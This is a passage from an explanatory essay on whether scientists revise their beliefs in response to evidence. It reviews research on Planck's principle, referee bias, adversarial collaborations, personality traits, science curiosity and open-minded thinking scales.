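Mitroff's scientists did not regard commitment as a failing. Nearly all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. One said that a good scientist will change a theory if most of the evidence goes against it, "but basically he's looking to defend it". He also said that researchers subconsciously give less priority to data that contradict them. Several argued that nobody would put up with the difficulty of collecting data about the Moon without some emotional stake in the answer. Mitroff grants that many of these reasons may be rationalisations, but the scientists who gave them thought of themselves as flexible and knew that they were partisan.

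### Planck's principle

If Planck was right, older scientists should take longer to accept a new theory. In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues tested this on Darwin's contemporaries in Britain, using the scientists' written opinions from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, until 1869. The sample was 78 people, according to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal. Among those who came to accept evolution during that decade, age made no difference to how soon they did so. The minority who had not accepted it by 1869 were on average almost ten years older than the rest, which fits Planck's claim.

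The sociologist Peter Messeri ran a similar test in the 1980s on plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large moving plates. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to work out when each began using the new theory or its immediate forerunners. Those who had done so by 1963, when most of the profession still rejected the idea, had been in science nineteen years longer on average than those who had not. The gap began to narrow in 1966, when strong evidence arrived from the sea floor, and then reversed. Messeri argues that backing an unpopular idea carries professional risks, which senior people are better able to bear. Planck's own story also fits his principle poorly. Messeri points out that the thesis on heat that Planck had struggled to get accepted won general agreement in little more than ten years, with help from Ludwig Boltzmann, fourteen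 years his senior.

Whole professions can change their minds quickly when the evidence is good. The physicist James Trefil writes that earth scientists gave up their belief in a fixed Earth in less than five years once the data came in. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives similar examples from chemistry and biology, and treats Joseph Priestley, who never accepted Lavoisier's new chemistry, as a clear exception. But these examples include only new ideas that won, so they leave out any good ideas that a hostile generation successfully suppressed. Most of the converts were also giving up a view they had learned from their teachers, which is probably easier than giving up one they had invented.

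Revolutions are rare, and Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at ordinary research instead. From a list of 12,935 elite academic life scientists, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups articles by subject to define the small fields in which each star had worked, matched these with similar fields whose star had survived, and compared how the two sets changed. If outsiders' articles rose by 12% in the fields that had lost a star and by 3% in the matched fields, for example, the 3% would reflect trends common to both and the other 9 points would be the effect of the death.

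After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field. Other scientists published 8.6% more on average, according to the working paper by Azoulay and colleagues. The newcomers' articles drew on a different body of literature and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

The study did not measure anyone's beliefs, so it does not show that the stars clung to bad theories. Azoulay and colleagues found no general pattern of stars using money or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. Some fields stayed closed even after the star died, especially where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but a star who was entirely open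 to evidence could still deter outsiders by being formidable. Azoulay and colleagues also note that tests of the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories have found little support for it.

### Judging results that go against one's own view

Scientists also judge each other's work as referees, who advise journals on what to publish. Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 people who had reviewed for a journal devoted to behaviourist psychology, and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists used rewards widely and had vigorously denied that rewards had this effect. All the referees read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that supported the behaviourists, and another saw the same data with the labels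 on two curves in the graph swapped, so that the results went against them. A third group saw no results, and two more saw ambiguous results, with a discussion that favoured the behaviourists in one version and went against them in the other.

The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It described the experimenters dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible.

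| Manuscript | Rating of methods (0–6) | Recommendation (0 = reject, 6 = accept) | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that suited behaviourists | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results that went against them | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Referees rated the same methods much higher when they produced a welcome result. The groups were small, however. The 25% and 71% in the first two rows were 3 of 12 referees and 10 of 14. Mahoney also inferred the referees' opinions from the journal they reviewed for, and had no comparison group of anti-behaviourists. Perhaps anyone would have found the second set of results less believable.

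For his 1993 paper *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Jonathan Koehler ran an experiment with graduate students in the sciences and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated research reports higher when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

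Koehler thought a Bayesian might be able to defend this behaviour, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a referee is 90% sure of a theory and thinks a new study has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a botched one 50% of the time. By the referee's estimate, a sound study has an 18% chance of contradicting the theory (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and a botched one has a 50% chance. If the study does contradict the theory, the referee should now think it only 26% likely to be sound. If it supports the theory, the figure is 62%. Two fair-minded referees who disagree about the theory should therefore also disagree about how likely the study is to be sound.

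But the same calculation requires the referee to become less sure of the theory. The contrary result has a probability of 30% if the theory is true and 70% if it is false, so her confidence should drop from 90% to 79%. If she marks the study down and then ignores it as a poor study, she is protecting her belief. We can't learn from Mahoney's and Koehler's results how often scientists go on to ignore studies they have marked down, just as we couldn't from the ratings of capital punishment studies. The result with the impossible group sizes is harder to explain away. Every manuscript contained them, and referees who look hard for errors only in unwelcome papers will let errors through in welcome ones.

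Scientists' opinions may also influence what they find. The economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau analysed the work of 71 teams, 158 researchers in all, who had used the same data to study whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their position on immigration policy beforehand. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for welfare than teams that opposed it, and much of the gap came from differences in how they set up their statistical analyses. An earlier analysis of the same project, by Breznau and a large group of colleagues, concluded that researchers' prior beliefs barely predicted the wide variation in their results. Both can be right if political views slightly shift the average result while many other choices make individual results vary widely. Political views could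 have this effect without anyone rejecting evidence, since each team could believe it was simply reporting what the data showed.

### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what each side predicts. This should be the strongest test of whether scientists will give up a theory, because they accept the experiment as fair before they know the result. But the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a leading promoter of the method, came to expect it to change few participants' minds.

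In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying. He would design an experiment to test her theory, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict it. When the result came out as he had predicted, within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it was compatible with her theory. He did the same when she tested his theory. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because each of them seemed so much cleverer after an unwelcome result.

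His explanation is that people normally reason forwards, from a theory to its consequences. Before a well-designed test, they find it hard to think of an additional assumption that would let their theory survive. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it and find the assumption much more easily.

Probability theory limits how much such an assumption can help. Suppose Treisman's theory and Kahneman's are equally likely to be right, and the result they observe had an 80% chance under his and a 10% chance under hers. Her confidence in her theory should fall from 50% to about 11%. She then thinks of an assumption that would make her theory predict this result. If she would have considered that assumption only 10% likely before the experiment, the result still had about a 10% chance under her theory, and her confidence should stay at about 11%. Adding the assumption afterwards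 is a legitimate defence only if it deserved more credit beforehand than she had given it. This is sometimes the case, because people can't think of everything in advance, but it can't be the case every time.

Kahneman concluded that people, including himself, hardly ever change their minds about anything important. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on experiments in behavioural priming, such as one in which people who had been thinking about old age walked more slowly. After other researchers had largely discredited this work, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not name any important opinion about how the mind works that he had changed as a result. This is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one man's experience, and the large shifts among McDiarmid's psychologists count against it. However, Kahneman was mostly talking about people defending their own work,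 which those psychologists rarely were.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted all 87 people involved in 18 adversarial collaborations, including the one on political rigidity. Of these, 29 people from 13 projects replied. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave complicated answers. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so the 34% may include people who thought only their opponent had. None of the 29 said that the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough.

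Some participants made real concessions. One said the collaboration had revealed that an analytical decision by their own team was partly responsible for the contradiction they were trying to resolve. Others said they now knew when their theory held and when their opponent's did. Conceding only in part may have been right, since one neutral arbiter thought the results had not justified anybody changing their mind entirely, and that both sides had probably been exaggerating beforehand. The sample is probably more open-minded than scientists in general, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration halfway replied. Isch and colleagues relied on what people remembered and did not measure beliefs before and after. Their study also had no non-scientists for comparison, so it can't show whether scientists are unusually attached to their theories.

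The biggest test so far concerned consciousness, on which the Templeton Foundation was funding five adversarial collaborations with $20 million. The theorists had to promise to take unfavourable results seriously, and neutral laboratories collected the data. Kahneman predicted that the theorists would break their promise in good faith. The Cogitate Consortium published the results of one of the projects in *Nature* in 2025. The project compared integrated information theory, which places consciousness mainly in densely interconnected areas at the back of the brain, with global neuronal workspace theory, according to which we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central role.

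The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. The first theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but they did not. The second predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. Other predictions of both theories succeeded. Neither camp gave up its theory, and each saw support for it in the results.

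Whether that breaks a promise depends on what the theorists do next. A theory that fails some of its tests and passes others may only need repair. Kahneman, borrowing from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, distinguishes theories that become more refined in response to unexpected findings from theories that their defenders merely patch up. He says other people can eventually tell which is happening, though the theorist may not.

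### Can a field learn if its members are stubborn?

Kahneman was not discouraged, because a field doesn't need every theorist to concede. By his account, the researchers behind behavioural priming never conceded, but the work is effectively dead because graduate students know better than to stake their careers on it. Planck's principle may therefore be right that new scientists settle the argument, but they can do so by choosing to work on something else, without waiting for the old ones to die.

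Some stubbornness may even be useful. One of Mitroff's scientists said that every idea "needs a personal representative" to save it from a premature death. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument more formally, in terms of how a scientific community should divide its labour. As an invented example, suppose ten laboratories are trying to solve a problem, and have a 60% chance of success if they all use the most promising approach. If two of them switch to an unfashionable approach, the other eight have a 55% chance and those two have a 20% chance. The chance that at least one group succeeds is now 1 − (0.45 × 0.80), or 64%, so the field does better if a few people pursue an idea that most of their colleagues reasonably doubt.

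This argument justifies working on an unlikely theory, but not believing it. The two laboratories could accept that they will probably fail and carry on. But scientists may find it hard to spend years on a theory they expect to be wrong, and exaggerating its chances could keep them going. Or they may exaggerate only in public. Another of Mitroff's interviewees said that scientists state their position more strongly than they believe it, because nobody listens to neutral statements. Colleagues who judged him by his papers and lectures would have thought him more stubborn than he was.

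Popper wrote that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", so he did not rely on each scientist being impartial. Such co-operation requires critics who can get a hearing. If a journal draws its referees from one school of thought, as in Mahoney's experiment, there may be no referee with an opposing bias to counter a biased verdict on an unwelcome paper. And if outsiders avoid a field while its star scientist is alive, criticism that should correct the star's mistakes may never be published.

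## Does a scientific temperament go with particular personality traits?

Popper relied on scientists to correct one another, whatever their individual temperaments. An older idea is that a scientific outlook is partly a matter of temperament. In *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher and psychologist William James divided thinkers into two types. The tender-minded go by principles and tend to be idealistic, religious and dogmatic. The tough-minded go by facts and tend to be materialistic, irreligious and sceptical. Most people would put scientists among the tough-minded, but James thought temperament "loads the evidence" for every thinker, so that hard-headed people lean towards a hard-headed picture of the universe before they hear the arguments. In terms of Bayes' rule, temperament would distort the likelihood ratio for both types.

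James was generalising from the philosophers he knew. Psychologists now use questionnaires, most often ones that measure five traits known as the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and a liking for new ideas and art. Conscientiousness covers order, care and self-control. Extraversion is sociability and assertiveness, agreeableness is warmth and readiness to cooperate, and neuroticism is proneness to anxiety and low moods. People rate how well short statements describe them, and the researcher averages their answers for each trait. Someone can score high on openness and still never give up an opinion, though openness sounds like the trait most relevant to revising beliefs.

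### How scientists differ from other people

The psychologist Gregory Feist published the standard review in 1998, pooling 26 studies that compared nearly 5,000 scientists and science students with other people. *Predicting interest in and attitudes toward science from personality* (Feist, 2012) reports that the widest gap in that review was in conscientiousness, where scientists scored about half a standard deviation higher (0.51). A randomly chosen scientist would score higher than a randomly chosen non-scientist about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Scientists were also more introverted, by 0.28 standard deviations.

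Feist's results on openness are confusing. In his 2012 paper, scientists score slightly higher than other people, by 0.11, but in *The psychology of scientific thought and behaviour* (2013) he says that they are lower. A forum post, *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists*, quotes a third account, in which Feist gives scientists a score of 0.30 on *low* openness. He probably scored the two ends of each trait separately, counting questionnaires about being imaginative towards high openness and those about being conventional or rigid towards low openness. Scientists could then score as a little more curious than other people and also somewhat more conventional.

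A later and much larger comparison, of 2,015 scientists with 78,753 people in other occupations, contradicts part of this. The scientists scored higher on openness and on tough-mindedness, a modern questionnaire trait named with James's term, and lower on conscientiousness and extraversion. These differences were statistically significant, but in groups that large, even a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation would be. Only the finding that scientists are less extraverted appears clearly in both sets of results. Feist also counted students and engineers as scientists, so the two comparisons covered somewhat different groups.

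Feist writes that the link with introversion is stronger among physical scientists and mathematicians than among social scientists. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study may therefore represent physicists poorly in temperament as well as in training.

Creative scientists differ from their colleagues in almost the opposite way that scientists differ from the public. In 28 studies that Feist pooled, the more creative scientists were more open (by about a third of a standard deviation), more confident and less conscientious. In an older study quoted in the forum post, Helson compared creative female mathematicians with less creative ones of equal IQ. Observers who did not know which were which described the creative ones as more rebellious and unconventional.

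Creative scientists may be open to experience without being ready to abandon a theory. Mitroff's interviewees considered three lunar theorists the least likely to change their minds, but also among the most creative people in the field. This is a small, hand-picked group, but it suggests that entertaining an odd idea and giving up one's own are different abilities. Openness questionnaires mostly cover the first.

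### Who enters science, and what science does to people

Even if scientists clearly differ from others in personality, this could be because science attracts people with certain traits, pushes out those who lack them, or changes those who stay. Feist's study of 655 undergraduates, with an average age of about 19, bears on the first possibility because a scientific career had not yet had time to shape them. Their interest in science correlated at about 0.15 with openness, 0.08 with conscientiousness and −0.10 with extraversion. Need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, had a stronger correlation, at 0.27. Personality and need for cognition together accounted for 9% of the differences in students' interest.

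So temperament has a small influence on who is drawn to science. Genes may contribute to this. The forum post quotes a 2008 paper by the psychologist Dean Simonton reporting that genetic differences account for between 32% and 57% of the variation in personality traits that go with scientific productivity. Science also seems to filter people by personality. Feist argues that someone who cannot work methodically is unlikely to become a productive scientist, and if such people leave, the average conscientiousness of scientists will rise without anybody's personality changing. To find out whether scientific training changes people, researchers would have to test them before and after it and compare them with similar people who chose another career.

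One group of statements in Feist's questionnaire included "Good scientists are willing to change their ideas". Students who scored higher on openness were more likely to agree with the statements in this group (correlations of 0.20 and 0.29 on two tests of openness). They had a somewhat better idea of how scientists ought to behave, but they might not behave that way themselves.

### Do the same traits predict belief change?

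Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, studied personality and opinion change in 1,199 Americans. They measured personality with ten short statements, two for each trait, then asked participants how far they supported slowing the economy to counter climate change, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each person then read a counterargument to their own position, supposedly from an unbiased expert report, rated how reasonable it was, and gave their opinion again. The researchers repeated the exercise with free trade.

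On each issue, about 43% of people moved towards the counterargument, just under half did not move, and 8% or 9% moved away from it. About one person in eight switched sides. Openness had no reliable effect on how reasonable people found the counterargument or on how far they moved. Conscientious people rated the counterargument as more reasonable than others did, but were slightly less persuaded by it. If Feist is right that scientists stand out mainly for their conscientiousness, they would be slightly harder to persuade than other people.

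The evidence for that last step is weak. The effect of conscientiousness on persuasion was significant only when Nai and colleagues combined the two issues. Their analysis also held constant how reasonable people found the argument, so it shows that conscientious people moved less than others who thought equally well of it. Conscientious people tended to find the argument more reasonable, which may have offset some of that difference overall. The questions were also about policy, and someone can accept an expert's point about the cost of slowing the economy but still think protecting the climate is worth it. The strength of the counterarguments as evidence was also unknown, so the people who moved furthest did not necessarily respond best.

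*New research examines the link between Big 5 personality traits and resistance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes a related study of 936 Swiss citizens by Valli and Nai, two of the same researchers. They gave participants an argument against their own view on banning face veils, then asked whether they had avoided the argument, tried to refute it, bolstered their own view or become upset. Openness was not associated with any of these reactions. Conscientious people were less likely to resist, especially by getting upset. Both studies used the same ten-statement personality test, which is too short to capture much detail, so a longer test might still find an effect of openness.

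Personality may be more closely related to which arguments persuade someone than to how easily they are persuaded in general. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), researchers trained an algorithm to predict whether people would change their beliefs after reading arguments, and its predictions improved when they added people's Big Five scores. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were among the traits that helped predict responses to emotional arguments. These results don't identify a type of person who follows the evidence.

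Need for cognition, the enjoyment of thinking hard, had the strongest link with interest in science among Feist's students, but it was a poor predictor of belief change in two experiments by Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues. In *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, they had 355 people in one experiment and 725 in the other read misinformation and later a correction. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, changed their attitudes more after the correction, while people with a higher need for cognition did not change theirs more.

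Dogmatism and need for closure, the wish for a definite answer, seem more relevant than openness, but much of the research compares questionnaire scores with political views. The review *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs* cites a meta-analysis of 133,796 people in 14 countries, in which conservatives scored higher than liberals on both traits. It adds that researchers have done little research on how rigidity helps create and maintain beliefs. The more direct results are mixed. *Differential Associations of Authoritarian Submission and Traditionalism with Fake-News Detection* mentions research in which people with more authoritarian attitudes revised their beliefs less after their predictions proved wrong. But when 373 students read an article for or against compulsory flu vaccination, they found it more credible if they agreed with it, and those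 who disliked ambiguity were no more biased than the rest.

A person's view of science may matter more than any of these traits. In *Endorsement of scientific inquiry promotes better evaluation of climate policy evidence*, people who thought more highly of scientific inquiry were better at telling strong evidence for a climate policy from weak evidence. This doesn't show that they changed their beliefs more readily, though. Researchers can also treat responsiveness as a trait of its own and measure it directly. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018) do this in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* by looking at how people revise their opinion of their own performance after feedback.

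### Science curiosity

Science curiosity is the strongest candidate for a trait that makes people follow unwelcome evidence. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2018), defines it as the motivation to seek out scientific information for personal pleasure. Kahan had found that people who were good at reasoning about science were often more divided along party lines than people who were not. He expected curiosity to increase this division too, but it did not.

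Curiosity about science is difficult to measure because most people like to appear interested in it. In surveys, four out of five Americans say they are interested in new discoveries. To avoid this problem, Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Interest in Science*, disguised their questionnaire as market research. They asked 2,267 American adults about their news habits, conversations, books and outings, and hid the questions about science among others on sport, crime, religion and celebrities. Partway through, participants had to choose a set of news stories on science, entertainment, sport or finance, one of which they would read and answer questions about. The researchers reasoned that hardly anyone would volunteer to be quizzed on science just to look good.

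Landrum and colleagues combined the answers into one score, giving more weight to the answers that best separated curious people from incurious ones. They then showed participants a ten-minute clip from a documentary about the evolution of colour vision, and let half of them switch it off whenever they liked. People with high scores watched for longer, found the clip more interesting and were more likely to ask for the full episode. The score predicted all this better than a test of science comprehension. Curiosity and comprehension were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.26 between comprehension and the part of the curiosity score based on self-reported interest.

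The group then compared curious and incurious people on politically contested risks such as climate change and fracking. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans moved further apart as comprehension rose, but the Cultural Cognition Project reports that both sides tended to move in the same direction as curiosity rose. Curious people of every political outlook were more likely to accept that humans are causing climate change.

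Curious liberals and curious conservatives can both be more likely to accept a claim than their incurious peers without being any less divided. Suppose that 80% of incurious liberals and 25% of incurious conservatives accept the claim, and that among curious people the figures are 90% and 35%. Acceptance is 10 points higher in both groups, but the gap is still 55 points. Kahan's own descriptions differ on this. In Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*, he makes the stronger claim that the most curious people tend to converge and are less divided than their incurious peers. The surveys also compare different people at one time, so curiosity may have led conservatives to accept climate science, or conservatives who already accepted it may have found science programmes more enjoyable.

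In an experiment published in 2017, Kahan and colleagues tried to find out why curious people were different. They showed people two headlines about climate change and asked them to pick the story that interested them most. One headline suited people who worry about the climate, and the other suited sceptics. The researchers also varied which headline presented its news as a surprise. One pair had a story with "still more evidence" that warming had slowed and a surprising report that Arctic ice was melting faster than expected. The other had a surprising report of growing Antarctic ice and a story with more evidence linking warming to extreme weather.

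People with little curiosity chose the story that suited their politics. Curious conservatives chose the surprising story about melting ice, while curious liberals chose the one about growing ice. Moderately curious people were 32 percentage points more likely than moderately incurious people to pick the story that went against their politics, with a margin of error of 19 points either way.

This is good evidence that curiosity changes what people are willing to read, but not that it changes how they respond afterwards. PBS reported that curious people were more likely to "engage and agree with" challenging information, but the experiment's result was about which headline they chose. Someone may read an unwelcome article out of interest and still reject what it says. The curious participants were also choosing something surprising. Much of the evidence that ought to change people's minds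 is dull, such as the fifth study to reach the same result, and a taste for novelty gives nobody a reason to read it. That taste could even lead people to prefer a striking result to a reliable one.

Kahan and his colleagues at first regarded their findings as preliminary, according to a conference press release, *Facts, beliefs, and identity* (2017). By the following year the Cultural Cognition Project was calling curiosity "a primary virtue of democratic citizenship" and proposing research on how to instil it. Other researchers have since shortened the scale. *Reducing the administrative demands of the science curiosity scale* tested two versions, one with only four questions, in three nationally representative surveys, and both worked well. This supports the scale more than the main experiment. Simila (2026), in *Evaluating the Psychometric Validity of Science Curiosity*, notes that only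 a handful of studies have found that curiosity offsets politically motivated reasoning. She also asked whether the scale measures anything distinct. Among her students, openness, intellectual humility and other kinds of curiosity together predicted science curiosity, though none stood out, and her sample was too small to settle the question.

Scientists would presumably score high on the scale, but partly because it counts reading books about research and attending science lectures, which they do for a living. A scientist with little interest in science could therefore outscore someone in another job who finds it fascinating.

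### From personality to changing one's mind

The argument from temperament is that scientists have more of some trait than other people, and that people with more of that trait change their minds more readily on evidence. Even if both claims are true, the resulting difference between scientists and other people can be very small, because it is the product of the two effects.

Take openness. Feist's students who were more open were also more interested in science, with a correlation of about 0.15. Suppose that openness also has a correlation of 0.10 with belief updating, which is more than Nai and colleagues found. If openness is the only thing connecting the two, the correlation between interest in science and updating is

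0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015

A researcher would need about 35,000 people to have a good chance (80%) of detecting a correlation that small.

The same calculation works for the gap between scientists and non-scientists. It multiplies their gap in the trait, in standard deviations, by the change in updating that goes with each standard deviation.

| Assumed gap in the trait | Assumed effect of the trait on updating | Resulting gap in updating | People needed in each group to detect it |
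|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (Feist on openness) | 0.10 | 0.011 | 130,000 |
| 0.51 (Feist on conscientiousness) | 0.10 | 0.051 | 6,000 |
| 1.00 (a very large gap) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 175 |

The effect of 0.10 in the first two rows is an assumption, and for conscientiousness it probably has the wrong sign. It may also be too small. Bowes and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the variation in belief shifts reflects stable differences between people. If that is right, measuring one shift per person will show only about half of the true correlation between a trait and a person's general readiness to update. But even doubling the effect in the second row to allow for this gives a gap of only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

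The multiplication also assumes that the trait is the only link between interest in science and updating, and there may be others. Scientists may learn to judge the quality of a study, or get used to colleagues telling them they are wrong, and either could make them update better whatever their personality. They may also be more attached to certain theories than other people are, which would make them update worse. The two correlations in the openness example barely limit how large such influences could be, because they are compatible with any direct correlation between interest in science and updating from about −0.97 to nearly +1.

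Comparing scientists with other people directly is therefore better than reasoning from their personalities. Vivalt and Coville questioned enough people to detect a gap like the one in the last row of the table, and the researchers in their sample showed no such advantage. The sample was far too small to detect gaps like those in the first two rows.

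## Do people who say beliefs should follow evidence act on it?

Openness and conscientiousness are broad traits that reveal little about how a person treats evidence. Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) ask people directly whether beliefs should change when the evidence does, and people who admire scientific reasoning might be expected to score high on them. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, who named the idea in 1985, treats it as a set of standards for good thinking, and someone can accept these standards without following them.

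### The trouble with the word "belief"

Respondents mark how strongly they agree with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Agreeing with other items, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" or "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions", lowers the score. Stanovich and Richard West first published their own scale in 1997. In 1999 their group added nine items on whether people treat their beliefs as part of themselves, such as "Certain beliefs are just too important to abandon". The scale grew to 41 items by 2007 and shrank to 30 by 2016 (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023, *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*).

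Other researchers built shorter scales of seven or eight items, at least half of them about revising beliefs. Scores on these scales correlated with religiosity at about −0.6, and in one case −0.70, whereas Stanovich and Toplak had consistently found −0.25 to −0.40 with their longer scales. Because the imprecision of questionnaires weakens correlations, a figure of −0.70 would imply that being devout and being closed-minded are almost the same thing.

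Stanovich and Toplak suspected that people's answers depended on what the word "belief" brought to mind. A secular person who reads that beliefs should change with evidence may think of something trivial, like preferring Pepsi to Coke, and agree. A religious person is more likely to think of their faith. To illustrate, Stanovich and Toplak imagine asking a secular respondent who has just agreed with the item whether new information would make them regret voting against Donald Trump in 2020. They admit that everyone who wrote the items was secular, and that they would have noticed the problem sooner if the results had come out the other way.

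To test the effect of wording, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, randomly gave 539 Americans one of two eight-item scales, one asking mostly about "beliefs" and the other about "opinions". With the "opinions" version, the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20, and the correlation with conservative opinions weakened from −0.55 to −0.36. The share of people who scored at or below the midpoint, which indicates resistance to evidence, dropped from 43% to 20%. The comparison was imperfect because Pennycook and colleagues also rewrote two items in other ways, and people may find opinions easier to give up than beliefs. But Stanovich and Toplak had already found in an experiment that the word "belief" affected religious respondents differently from others.

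The 13-item scale that Stanovich and Toplak now recommend uses the words "opinions" and "conclusions". They had already dropped items that built in a political outlook, such as one that lowered people's scores for taking moral guidance from religious authorities when no item did the same for secular authorities. Scores still correlate with religiosity at about −0.20 to −0.30, and Stanovich and Toplak accept that correlation as real.

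### What high scorers believe

Pennycook and colleagues surveyed 1,692 Americans in three studies, including the wording experiment, and compared respondents' AOT scores with their views on many subjects. In the first study, of 375 workers on Mechanical Turk, AOT scores had a correlation of 0.65 with acceptance of scientific claims, including evolution, the Big Bang, human-caused warming, and the safety of vaccines and genetically modified food. High scorers were also less likely to believe in God, extrasensory perception or conspiracy theories, and they were more liberal.

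Those workers leaned heavily to the left, and their questionnaire used the problematic word "belief". In the later studies, which had more representative samples and the "opinion" wording, the correlation with accepting science was 0.39 and then 0.35, which is still strong for a short questionnaire. Cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting first answer, had weaker correlations with accepting science in the same studies, at 0.26 and 0.18.

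The third study had 778 participants, enough to compare the parties. In the table, a positive number means that people with higher AOT scores were more likely to hold the view.

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy theories | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Paranormal claims | −0.33 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Religious claims | −0.27 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
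| Conservative opinions | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

The score predicts almost everything among Democrats. Among Republicans, it predicts acceptance of some scientific claims, such as the value of stem cell research and the safety of vaccines, but not of the most politically divisive ones, which concern global warming, evolution and the Big Bang.

Pennycook and colleagues consider several explanations. Republicans might have answered more carelessly, but they admitted to answering at random about as often as Democrats did. Their answers to the science questions were somewhat less consistent, which weakens correlations. Adjusting for this with the standard formula raises the Republican correlation with accepting science from 0.19 to about 0.30, but it also raises the Democratic one from 0.46 to about 0.66, so the gap remains. They also consider Baron's suggestion that the Democratic Party contains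 more varied people, which would leave more variation for the score to predict.

Conservatives may also resist the questions because they hear "evidence" as a liberal word. But cognitive reflection, measured with nonpolitical puzzles, was a weaker predictor among Republicans too. Pennycook and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that conservatives' beliefs may depend more on the groups and authorities they trust.

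### Holding scientific views without ever changing one's mind

A person can accept every scientific claim on a survey without ever having revised a belief. Suppose Anna grew up with parents and teachers who accepted evolution, and has always been 99% sure of it. Ben grew up in a community that rejected it and was only 5% sure, until he read about the fossil record and moved to 50%. Anna would look more scientific on the survey, even though only Ben changed his mind, multiplying the odds he gave to evolution by 19.

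Pennycook and colleagues interpret their results as suggesting that people's attitude to evidence shapes their beliefs over many years. Their beliefs could also shape their stated attitude to evidence. Someone who accepts mainstream science, and knows that scientists praise open-mindedness, may agree with the AOT items because the items seem to fit their existing views. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot settle this with correlations. They recommend measuring AOT in adolescents and following their beliefs as they grow up, since an experiment lasting a few minutes could hardly reproduce a process that takes years.

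The results on nuclear power do not fit well with the idea that high scorers follow the evidence. Pennycook and colleagues treated the view that nuclear power is safe and viable as the scientific position, but among Democrats, higher scorers were *less* likely to accept it (−0.20). Politics cannot explain the whole pattern, because high-scoring Democrats were slightly more likely than others to accept that genetically modified food is safe and that intelligence is partly inherited.

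In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak looked for claims that would separate open-mindedness from liberalism. AOT scores correlated with liberal views (0.36). But the belief that Trump's campaign staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him correlated positively with liberal views (0.34) and negatively with AOT scores (−0.15). High AOT scorers were also better at telling real conspiracies from false ones. So the scale measures something other than political allegiance, and higher scores go with more accurate beliefs. But this study, too, recorded only what people believed at one moment.

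*Cognitive styles and psi*, which included a ten-item scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT), found that researchers who study psychic phenomena have a thinking style closer to that of sceptics than of ordinary believers. People can therefore take an unpopular hypothesis seriously without sharing the thinking style of most people who believe it.

### Why open-minded people are still biased towards their own side

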